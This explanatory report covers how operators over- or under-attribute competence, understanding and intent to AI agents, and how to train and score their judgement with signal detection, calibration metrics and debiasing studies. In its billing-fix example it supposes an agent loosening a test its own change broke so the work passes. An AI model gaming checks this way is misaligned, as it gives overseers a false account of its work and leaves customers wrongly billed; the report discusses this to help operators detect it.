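# Training operators to judge what AI agents understand and intend

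## What operators attribute to AI agents, and the two ways of being wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human input. Its operator is the person who assigns the work, monitors it or approves the result, and who can stop or overrule the agent. Operators seldom see everything an agent did, so they rely on its output, its own account of the work and past experience to judge what it can do, whether it has understood the task and what it is trying to achieve. These judgements are called attributions. Over-attribution means crediting an agent with more competence, understanding or intent than its behaviour supports, and under-attribution means crediting it with less. Operators make both errors, which complicates training because a course that corrects one can easily worsen the other.

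Agents now do a lot of work on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by the evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on METR's November 2026 update and says that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Agents do less well on work that calls for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models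 on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### One review, three judgements

Suppose a software company's billing system charges customers for a full month when they cancel halfway through. An engineer gives the bug to an agent, which finishes within an hour. It has changed fourteen files, added six new tests and written a clear, confident summary. According to the summary, the bug was in how the system counts days, the agent has corrected it, and every test passes. The engineer can accept the change, check it, or reject it and fix the bug herself.

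In 2026, people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, by the company's own count. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) writes that an agent can produce a thousand lines of code faster than he can read a paragraph. Because people read no faster than before, he says, the bottleneck is now a person being confident that a change is right.

The engineer's confidence depends partly on whether she thinks the agent is competent, meaning able to do this kind of work at all. It built a flawless reporting page last week, so she may assume it can do billing too, which could be over-attribution. Or she may remember an older agent that botched a date calculation in the spring and still redo all date work by hand, which could be under-attribution. A single success or failure is weak evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer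 and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A capable model may fail because of how someone worded the request or what output format they demanded. The engineer is also judging more than the model, because an agent consists of a language model plus a harness, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and tracks the task's progress. A capacity the bare model lacks can appear once the harness lets it run code and read the error messages, so an engineer whose impressions come from chatbots will probably rate agents too low.

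Understanding, by contrast, is whether the agent has grasped what is important in the task. Suppose the company promised its annual customers different cancellation terms in a contract that nobody mentioned. A very able agent could write excellent code and still overcharge every one of them. The engineer over-attributes understanding if she concludes from the right vocabulary in the summary that the agent must have considered the annual plans. She under-attributes it if she thinks of the agent as glorified autocomplete and skims past a line in the summary that flags annual plans as a doubtful case.

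Researchers remain divided on whether language models understand anything in a deeper sense. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial way. The engineer can do her job without an answer, as long as she knows whether the agent's work will reflect the facts that matter, including in cases that nobody spelled out. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that it will. The same textbook describes "Potemkin understanding", in which a model correctly defines a concept such as an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fails to apply it, in ways that no person who could give the definition would.

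Operators also attribute intent, the outcome toward which the agent directs its work. The engineer asked for correct bills, but an agent can pursue a stand-in, passing tests, for instance by loosening an old test that its own change had broken. She over-attributes intent if she assumes the agent is loyal and would have told her about any shortcut. She may also find the loosened test and conclude that the agent planned to deceive her, when the evidence shows only a change that made a test pass. She would under-attribute intent if she dismissed the loosened test as a random glitch when the agent had done the same thing in four of its last five tasks.

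Attributing intent to an agent here does not imply that it wants things as people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals because this is the most effective way to predict it. On that reading, attributing intent to an agent means predicting what it will do when the test and the customer's interest diverge.

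Keeping the three judgements separate is useful because each depends on different evidence. The engineer can learn something about the agent's competence by running the new code on last month's cancellations, about its understanding by looking at how the change treats annual plans, and about its intent by checking which old tests it altered. A general feeling that the agent is "good" or "unreliable" combines the three judgements, so it doesn't help her decide what to check.

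### From belief to act

An attribution is a belief about the agent, while reliance is what the operator does with a particular piece of its work. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Many things besides the attribution can affect reliance. In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether operators use a system. They added that these factors interact, and that individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict.

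So the engineer may doubt the agent and still accept its change because the invoices go out at noon. A colleague who thinks highly of the agent may read all fourteen files because company rules require it for billing code. Even operators with accurate beliefs about an agent can make mistakes. If the engineer knows that the agent gets four fixes in five right, she will still sometimes accept a bad one, and that alone doesn't show that she overrates it.

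*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that trust calibration, a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is, differs from appropriate reliance. Yet studies measure the two in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI's advice. If a training course lowers that count, participants may understand the agent better, or they may just be more nervous about following its advice.

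### What automation research calls these errors

Long before language models, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse." They trace disuse mostly to false alarms, which often happen because designers ignore how rare the alarming condition is. If a fault occurs once in ten thousand hours, even a good detector's alarms will usually be false, and operators learn to ignore them. Operators seem likely to ignore an agent's requests for confirmation too if it makes them at every trivial step. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, "abuse," for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of whatever the machine does. Osmani's history of code review describes a partly similar situation, in which review kept pace with writing only because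 senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors could produce it, which nobody had planned.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendations, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the system, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The engineer makes an error of commission if she merges a faulty change because the summary recommends it, and an error of omission if she never thinks about annual plans because the agent gave no warning about them.

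Complacency is a related drop in attention that sets in when a system seems to be working. Kahn and colleagues count this reduced vigilance as part of automation bias. They cite Tesla's then-president, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash, in 2016, and wrote that he "got so comfortable" that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. The two ideas still seem worth separating, because a complacent operator isn't looking, while an operator with automation bias may look, see contrary evidence and side with the machine anyway. The British Post Office did roughly that when a faulty accounting system showed money missing from its branches. Users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them, and 736 sub-postmasters were then wrongfully prosecuted. Kahn and colleagues also describe the reverse in the US Navy's AEGIS combat system,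 where a bias against the automation caused the harm.

### The human yardstick

People overrate agents partly because agents write well. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human-like properties, such as emotions, intentions and understanding, to things that are not human. People do it with animals, clouds and moving triangles, but language is an especially strong trigger. Until recently, almost everything that produced open-ended, meaningful language was a person, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore use a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. Freire and colleagues call the result linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. An older term is the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users read far more understanding into it than its mechanisms justified. Freire and colleagues warn that knowing one is dealing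 with a computer may not be enough to prevent the impression. Training that only reminds operators of this may therefore not work.

The opposite mistake is anthropodenial, a term that the primatologist Frans de Waal coined and that van Duijn and colleagues apply to AI. It covers dismissing a capacity because the system doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way, and holding models to standards that people would not meet either. An engineer holds an agent to such a standard when she rejects its fix over one clumsy variable name, though her colleagues' code is full of them.

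Anthropomorphism and anthropodenial correspond only loosely to over-attribution and under-attribution. The Post Office myth that systems like its accounting software are infallible was over-attribution, but nobody needed to imagine a mind in the software to believe it. Comparing an agent with a person can also make it look less capable than it is. People who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones, so someone who watches an agent fumble a simple request may conclude that it can't do hard ones, though an agent's abilities can be distributed quite differently. Freire and colleagues say that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be warranted, and they argue for making them one capacity at a time. An operator would therefore ask "does it handle dates correctly in this codebase?" rather than "is it smart?"

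### Why "trust it less" is not enough

Warning operators against over-reliance can increase their total mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an agent submits 100 fixes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and an engineer accepts 75 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Her manager then tells everyone to trust the agent less, and she becomes stricter with every fix. Of the next 100 fixes, which are of the same quality, she accepts 64 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Five fewer bad fixes reach customers, but she rejects 16 good fixes instead of 5, so her total mistakes rise from 20 to 26.

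The warning didn't identify which fixes were bad, so its only direct effect could be to make her more reluctant to accept any fix. It might also prompt her to check more, which takes time but does produce information. The manager may be right to want a stricter engineer where a wrong bill does far more harm than rejecting a good fix. But greater reluctance still means rejecting more good fixes along with the bad ones, and telling her to trust the agent more would mean accepting more of both.

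Better judgement can mean better calibration or better discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, so that of all the fixes the engineer calls 80% likely to be correct, 80% are. Discrimination is the ability to tell the agent's right outputs from its wrong ones, whatever the overall level of trust. A person can have either without the other. If the engineer says "80%" about every one of the 100 fixes, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her find the 20 bad ones. Her colleague might pick out most of the bad ones but then say he is 99% sure of the rest, when only 90% of those are correct. Researchers can score both qualities if someone can establish which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol object that for many real decisions, nobody can.

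Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to reduce a known systematic error of judgement. It can be a simple lecture on how language models fail, or practice with outcome feedback, where the operator learns the right answer after each judgement. For this practice, trainers may plant known errors, called seeded faults, in the agent's output for the operator to find.

However operators are trained, the gains matter little unless they last outside the classroom. Transfer is the use of a trained skill on tasks, errors or systems that were not in the training, as when an engineer who practised on billing bugs also gets better at judging an agent's security fixes. Decay is the loss of the skill over time without practice. With AI agents, decay is hard to distinguish from failed transfer, because an engineer who judges worse after seven months may have forgotten what she learned, or may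 be applying it to a newer agent that it doesn't fit. If the length of task that agents can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best agents in August will manage tasks nearly four times as long as the best agents in January could. An engineer who kept an estimate of competence that was accurate in January would by then be under-attributing.

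## What counts as a correct attribution, and how to score operators against it

To say that an engineer underrates an agent, trainers need to know how good the agent is. Measuring its competence seems feasible, but researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything. Trainers can get around this disagreement by turning each attribution into a prediction that could fail. For example, if the engineer believes the agent understands her company's cancellation rules, she should expect its code to bill annual customers correctly even when the request doesn't mention them. Trainers can then test that prediction by running the code.

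### Attributions as predictions

Competence becomes a success rate on a particular type of task. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, explain why the type matters by comparing two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better overall, but its failures are random. They consider the first safer because a human can take over when it gets dark. An operator can also take over from an agent if she knows which types of task it tends to fail, so an answer key needs separate success rates for date fixes, security patches and so on.

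An overall average can also be wrong for the work that an operator hands over. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares what a model knows to the pylons of a bridge, and the tasks it has to guess at to the spans between them. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. In the same way, Gans's users run into an AI system's weak spots more often than a simple count of those spots would suggest. The bridge is only a thought experiment, but it supports weighting each type of task by how often operators assign it.

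How narrow a type should be is a judgement call. "Billing" is too broad if the agent handles monthly plans well but gets leap years wrong. "Leap-year refunds for annual customers" may be so narrow that the agent has only done three. A usable entry might read "41 of 50 date fixes correct, in this codebase, with this harness, in November."

An agent counts as understanding a task if it still succeeds when the wording or conditions change. To test this, the trainer makes two kinds of change to a task. Some shouldn't affect the answer, such as new customer names or a differently phrased request. Others should, such as a contract that gives annual customers a refund. An agent that understands the task will bill the same amount after the first kind of change and a different, correct amount after the second. The trainer needs both kinds because an agent that ignored the contract would still look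 consistent if only the names changed.

An attribution of intent predicts how the agent will act when circumstances change. Suppose the agent loosened an old test that its own change had broken, and the engineer concluded that it aims to pass tests whether or not the bills are right. If she is right, the agent will do it again when loosening a test is the quickest way to pass, but not when an honest fix is just as quick. A trainer can set up both situations and watch, provided that the agent can't tell the rerun from real work. If it alters tests at random in both, the engineer was wrong about its aim, even though she was right that it altered a test.

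### Does this leave out what "understanding" means?

A critic could object that the trainers have replaced a hard question, whether the agent understands, with an easier one about its behaviour, and still call the trait "understanding". To understand a contract is to grasp what it means, and correct behaviour is at best a sign of that. A lookup table that listed the right response to every possible version of the billing task would pass every variation. Nobody would want to say that it understood billing, but an operator who said so would get full marks.

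The critic is right that the word has become narrower. But if an agent responded correctly to every version of the task, the engineer should supervise it the same way whether or not it used a lookup table. The philosophical question stays open, and her view on it doesn't affect her score.

The objection is still partly right because no trainer can test every version. Suppose the agent passes twelve variations by reacting to the word "annual." It will fail on a thirteenth that says "yearly," and an operator who knew its method would have predicted the failure. So the agent's method is useful evidence about untested cases. The answer key should also list the variations the trainer tried, because "understands the cancellation rules" is an extrapolation from the fact that the agent billed correctly across those twelve changes.

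Some decisions have no answer key. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because it's shorter, which is true. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is badly hurt. Anyone scoring the tool could have checked only its claim about distance, but the right choice depended on something else. Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction between small-world problems, where someone can list the options and outcomes in advance, and large-world problems, where even the goals may be unsettled. They add that an AI system may change what its user wants, and with it the standard for judging the system's advice.

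A trainer can check whether the billing agent's refunds match the contract, but not whether the company should have offered a more generous one. Training scored against an answer key will therefore use small-world tasks. These tasks make up a lot of an operator's work, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how she will handle an agent's advice on what the company should do next.

### Failures that don't show a lack of competence

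The answer key can also be unfair to the agent, because one poor performance doesn't prove a lack of competence. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two neglected ways people underrate language models by judging them against humans.

They call the first auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking how a side factor can keep a competent model from performing well. Suppose the agent got annual plans wrong because nobody had given it access to the folder of contracts. If the trainer writes down "can't handle annual plans," the answer key contains an under-attribution, and operators will earn marks for repeating it. "Fails on annual plans without the contracts folder" would be accurate, and more useful because the engineer can fix the missing access.

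The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. An agent might find the billing bug by running ten thousand invented cancellations, where a person would have read the code. An engineer may reasonably ask whether that method would miss rare cases, but she shows the bias if she marks the agent down for the method without checking. Scoring predictions by results protects fairly well against this bias but not against auxiliary oversight, because in those cases the agent really did fail.

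A recent benchmark illustrates how large the gap can be between being able to do a task and doing it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

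On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter test required a model to get all four members of a family right across repeated attempts, and the same five averaged about 86% on it, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. So their failures on these questions come from inconsistent use of a capacity they do have.

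An operator can misjudge such a model in either direction. If she sees 97% and expects every variation to go right, she over-attributes understanding, in the sense used here, by about 11 percentage points. If she sees the model miscount some coffee mugs and decides that it can't count, she under-attributes competence. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) points out that small error rates also add up over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will more likely than not have made a mistake by step 23.

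These percentages don't carry over to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during development, and chose ones where failure would look absurd. They also tested models on single questions without tools, to exclude the effects of the harness. Image perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which may matter little to someone whose agent only edits code. An operator's answer key must therefore be based on her own agent doing her own kind of task.

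### How people generalise from one answer

Operators have to form opinions before they have such a key. They see an agent do one task and guess how well it will do others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, named this the human generalization function, the rule by which a person who sees a model's answer to one question forms a belief about its answer to another.

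Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to measure how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the survey increasingly used pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. People were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well which pairs would lead to a revision, so people's generalisations follow patterns.

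The ways people generalize from one answer to another often work badly for language models. People who saw a 2023 model correctly track which soccer player ended up in which position became more confident about an almost identical puzzle, which the model got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also give a simple example of how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic, and its user learns this and gives it only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it can do all of mathematics, gives it every kind of problem, and gets more errors.

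To see how well real models fit people's expectations, they scored each belief as

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is how much weight wrong answers get. A user with a given α should hand over a question only if b is at least α/(1 + α). With α at 1, that means anything above 50%. With α at 99, it means 99%.

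GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379, against 0.392 for a far weaker model). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. But the gap at 99% is small, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a small language model rather than observing real deployments. All eight models are also long out of date. The idea of grading people's expectations of a model separately from the model has lasted better. In another 2024 test, which Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, people did barely better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

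### Scoring what operators accept and reject

With an answer key, a trainer can count two kinds of mistake. The over-reliance rate is the share of faulty outputs that the operator accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of good outputs that she rejects. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes merely because the agent produces a smaller share of faulty outputs.

To separate discrimination from general suspicion, researchers use signal detection theory, which treats the operator as someone trying to detect faults. H is the share of faulty outputs that she rejects and F is the share of good outputs that she rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Two formulas follow:

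d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is 0 for an operator who rejects good and faulty work equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much it takes for her to reject something. A positive c means she leans towards accepting, and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting. The formulas assume that an operator's suspicions about good and faulty outputs form two bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of people. They also break down if she catches every fault or none, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count.

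In an invented example, an operator reviews 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty. Without training, she accepts 76 of the 80 good ones and 14 of the 20 faulty ones. Training A consists of alarming stories about AI failures and makes her suspicious of everything. Training B teaches her what faults look like.

| | No training | Training A (suspicion) | Training B (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 60 | 76 |
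| Faulty outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| c | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cost if a missed fault counts as 10 | 144 | 90 | 74 |

For the untrained operator, H is 6/20, or 0.30, and F is 4/80, or 0.05, so d′ is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. Both kinds of training halve her over-reliance rate, and they would look equally good in a study that reported only that rate. But Training A changes only her criterion. Her d′ stays at about 1.1, and she now rejects 20 good outputs instead of 4. After Training B she catches the same 13 faults without rejecting any more good outputs. Her criterion also falls after Training B, even though her under-reliance rate hasn't changed, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves and the curves have moved apart.

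Training A ranks last on accuracy, the share of outputs an operator handles correctly. But accuracy is a poor guide when most outputs are good. Someone who accepted all 100 without looking would score 80%, almost as high as the untrained operator and well above the suspicious one.

### When missed faults cost more

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. Suppose a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection. The untrained operator's mistakes then do 14 × 10 + 4 = 144 units of harm, and after Training A they do 7 × 10 + 20 = 90. Training A made her more suspicious and taught her nothing about spotting faults, but in this example it is better than no training whenever a missed fault does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A manager may therefore be right to run a scary seminar for people who approve payments.

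Training B does better still, with a cost of 74. But the ranking depends on where each operator sets her criterion as well as on how well she can tell faulty outputs from good ones. An untrained operator who became very strict could catch 18 of the 20 faults while rejecting 46 good outputs. Her d′ would still be about 1.1, but her cost would be 20 + 46 = 66, lower than after Training B. Better discrimination helps most when the operator also knows how serious each kind of mistake is. An operator with Training B who became strict enough to catch the same 18 faults would reject only 18 good outputs, for a cost of 38.

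The threshold from Vafa and colleagues' formula leads to the same recommendation. With α at 10, an operator should accept an output only if she is at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure it is right. The agent is right 80% of the time, so she should reject any output she knows nothing else about. Rejecting all 100 would give a total loss of 80, which is lower than the loss under Training A. With these penalties, an agent that is wrong one time in five is of little use unless someone can tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

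Trainers therefore need to agree on how much weight to give each type of mistake before they compare courses. If they choose the weights afterwards, they can make either course look better than no training. The appropriate weights will also differ between jobs, so it makes sense to report H and F themselves and let each employer apply its own.

### Agreement rates and trust questionnaires

Many studies simply count how often people accept the AI's output. In the example, the untrained operator accepts 90 outputs, the suspicious one 67 and the discriminating one 83. If training is judged by how much it reduces acceptance, Training A looks more effective.

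Aiming for an acceptance rate equal to the agent's success rate doesn't help. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 outputs are good and an operator accepts 80 at random. On average she would accept 64 good outputs and 16 faulty ones, so her trust would match the agent's reliability, but her d′ would be 0.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They left out studies that had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. They argue that when a system is usually right, people who simply comply will agree with it often and perform well, so these measures don't show whether they could have recognised bad advice. People may also agree with the AI because they would have reached the same answer alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments dealt with this by having people decide first,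 see the AI's advice and then decide again. That works for a quick judgement about a picture, but it's much harder with agents, because an engineer who had to fix the billing bug herself before seeing the agent's fix would have little need for the agent.

Another problem with trust questionnaires is that people may not separate the things the questions ask about. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated the system's accuracy, with a bonus for good estimates. They had trouble telling the three apart. So if an operator's trust rating goes up after a course, she may have found the agent more accurate or may just feel warmer towards it.

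In a study by Ventura and colleagues, participants' answers varied much more with the set of lesions they happened to see than with what they had been told beforehand. Trainers comparing two courses should therefore give both groups the same outputs, or shuffle the outputs between them. Otherwise one group may look better trained because it got the easier faults.

A trust rating also has no obvious right value. After Training B, an operator has no reason to trust the agent less in general, since it is still right 80% of the time. Her view of particular outputs has changed, but a general questionnaire doesn't measure that.

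### Scoring confidence

Accepting or rejecting is a yes-or-no decision, and it hides how sure the operator was. If she also states a probability that each output is correct, trainers can score her calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The trainer sorts her judgements into groups by stated confidence, say 50–60%, 60–70% and so on, and works out

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |aₖ − pₖ|

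where nₖ is the number of judgements in group k, n is the total, aₖ is the share of outputs in the group that were correct and pₖ is her average stated confidence there. Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared gap between each stated probability pᵢ and what happened, with yᵢ as 1 for a correct output and 0 for a faulty one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is again perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

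ECE and the Brier score can rank two operators differently. An engineer who gives each of 100 fixes an 80% chance of being right, when 80 of them are, has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose her colleague gives 20 of those fixes a 40% chance, and 8 of them are right. He gives the other 80 a 99% chance, and 72 are right. His ECE is worse, at 0.07, because he is overconfident about the 80. His Brier score is better, at 0.13, and he is the more useful reviewer because the 20 fixes he doubted include 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

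The engineer's colleague gets a better Brier score because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, the score splits into calibration and refinement, which is related to discrimination. The engineer gets 0 for calibration and 0.16 for refinement, and her colleague gets about 0.006 and 0.12, where lower is better for both. Reporting the parts separately is useful because they may need different training. The psychologists Stone and Opel, for instance, improved calibration with one kind of feedback and discrimination with another.

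Brier scores are hard to compare between agents. If the next agent is right 95% of the time, an operator who says "95%" about everything scores 0.05 without having learned anything about its faults. Pacchiardi and colleagues list two alternatives. One rescales the Brier score so that always stating the agent's average success rate scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The other, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen good output got a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one. An operator who guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5 however good the agent is, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

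### How many faults a test needs

All these scores are imprecise when they come from a short test of one person. Suppose an operator catches 13 of 20 seeded faults, or 65%. If each fault was an independent trial with the same chance of detection, the 95% binomial interval for her true detection rate runs from about 41% to 85%. Even an operator who caught all 20 could have a true rate as low as 83%, which would mean missing about one fault in six.

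A pass mark doesn't solve this. If the pass mark is 13, someone who really catches only half of all faults will still pass about 13% of the time, and she can raise her chances by retaking the test.

Improvement is just as hard to establish. The operator in the example caught 6 of 20 before Training B, which gives an interval from about 12% to 54%. After training she caught 13 of 20, more than twice as many, but the two intervals overlap. Even if her detection rate hadn't changed, two batches of 20 could differ by that much up to about 4% of the time. Her d′ of 2.0 after training has a margin of roughly ±0.7.

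Estimating one operator's detection rate to within 10 percentage points either way takes around 90 faults, and estimating it to within 5 points takes around 350. If a fifth of outputs are faulty, as in the example, 90 faults means reviewing 450 outputs, which takes 75 hours at ten minutes each. A trainer could save time by making half the outputs faulty, but operators who notice will probably become more suspicious, and the test will no longer measure the criterion they use at work. The faults also have to vary, because ninety copies of the same date error would give a precise estimate only of her ability to spot that error.

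A group's average detection rate can be measured more precisely than an individual's rate, because chance results average out. With 50 operators on each course and 20 faults per operator, the average for each course is accurate to within about 5 points, assuming that operators' true rates have a standard deviation of around 15 points. A short test can therefore show that a course works on average without showing which operators it helped.

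## What debiasing and calibration experiments achieved

Long before there were AI agents to supervise, psychologists trained volunteers to make better judgements and tested them on trivia questions, art slides, football games and business cases. Many volunteers improved, which is the main reason to think that training operators could work. But some courses that looked successful may have done little more than lower people's confidence, which wouldn't help an operator who already underrates her agent.

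### One session of feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe the procedure. Participants chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and said how likely they were to be right. After each session, they received several scores and a graph comparing their stated confidence with their success rate, and spent five to ten minutes discussing this feedback.

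Participants learned a lot, almost all of it from the first 200 judgements and one short feedback conversation. The other 2,000 judgements added little. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. This suggests a short course could be enough, though the two experiments trained only 24 people in total. About a third of all participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so a course for everyone would waste some people's time.

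A single session may be enough because the error is fairly simple. Someone who finds out that her "100% sure" answers are right 80% of the time can start saying 80% without learning any more trivia. But because she knows no more trivia than before, she won't get better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, and Stone and Opel report that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had no effect on discrimination.

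Stone and Opel also describe a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, whose participants forecast the results of football games. Feedback on the forecasters' calibration improved it, mostly by reducing overconfidence, but didn't change their discrimination. Another group got feedback on its discrimination scores and didn't improve on any measure. Telling an engineer that her d′ is 1.1 probably wouldn't help either, because she couldn't learn from the number what she had overlooked in the fixes she misjudged.

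### Confidence and knowledge need different lessons

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination are separate skills. They recruited 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history and showed them 100 slides of artworks. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as Renaissance rather than Medieval. After training, they judged 100 new slides. Half the slides in each set were easy and half were hard, based on how an earlier group of students had done on them.

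One group received performance feedback, meaning information about how good their own judgements were. Each student got a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group received environmental feedback, meaning information about the thing they were judging. They heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise each period, took notes on a handout and practised on 20 slides they had already seen. A third group did an unrelated task. The results for the hard slides, before and after training, were:

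| | Performance feedback | Environmental feedback | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Discrimination index (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Each kind of training improved one skill but not the other. Stone and Opel don't dwell on how the Brier scores compare with 0.25, the score for answering "50%" every time. On hard slides, all three groups started out worse than that. Performance feedback brought students closer to 0.25 but not past it. Only the students who had learned some art history ended up with a better score.

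On the easy slides, the lecture raised correct answers from 74% to 81%, but it also raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the handout made each period's characteristics sound like firm rules, so students assumed they had learned more than they had. The assumption was reasonable, since nobody had shown them their results. Stone and Opel compare the result to a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and students read more and more about one man's life. They grew more confident in their answers about him but barely more accurate.

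So a course for operators needs more than a lesson on how agents fail. Suppose the engineer reviewing billing fixes learns to recognise the five most common date errors. She will probably catch more faults, but she may also become too sure that any fix without those errors is fine. Stone and Opel therefore recommend giving both kinds of feedback, but none of their groups got both, so they didn't test whether the benefits add up. If a trainer combines them, it seems sensible to teach the faults first and then score a fresh batch of judgements, because a calibration graph from before the lesson would reflect judgements the operator made when she knew less.

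Stone and Opel's experiment also can't show how long either skill lasts, because it took about two hours and both trained groups could look at their notes during the final test.

### Better calibrated or just less confident

The students who got performance feedback improved mostly by avoiding answers of 0% or 100% and keeping most of their answers between 30% and 70%. This suited the hard slides, where people were guessing. On the easy slides they overcorrected slightly, going from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident.

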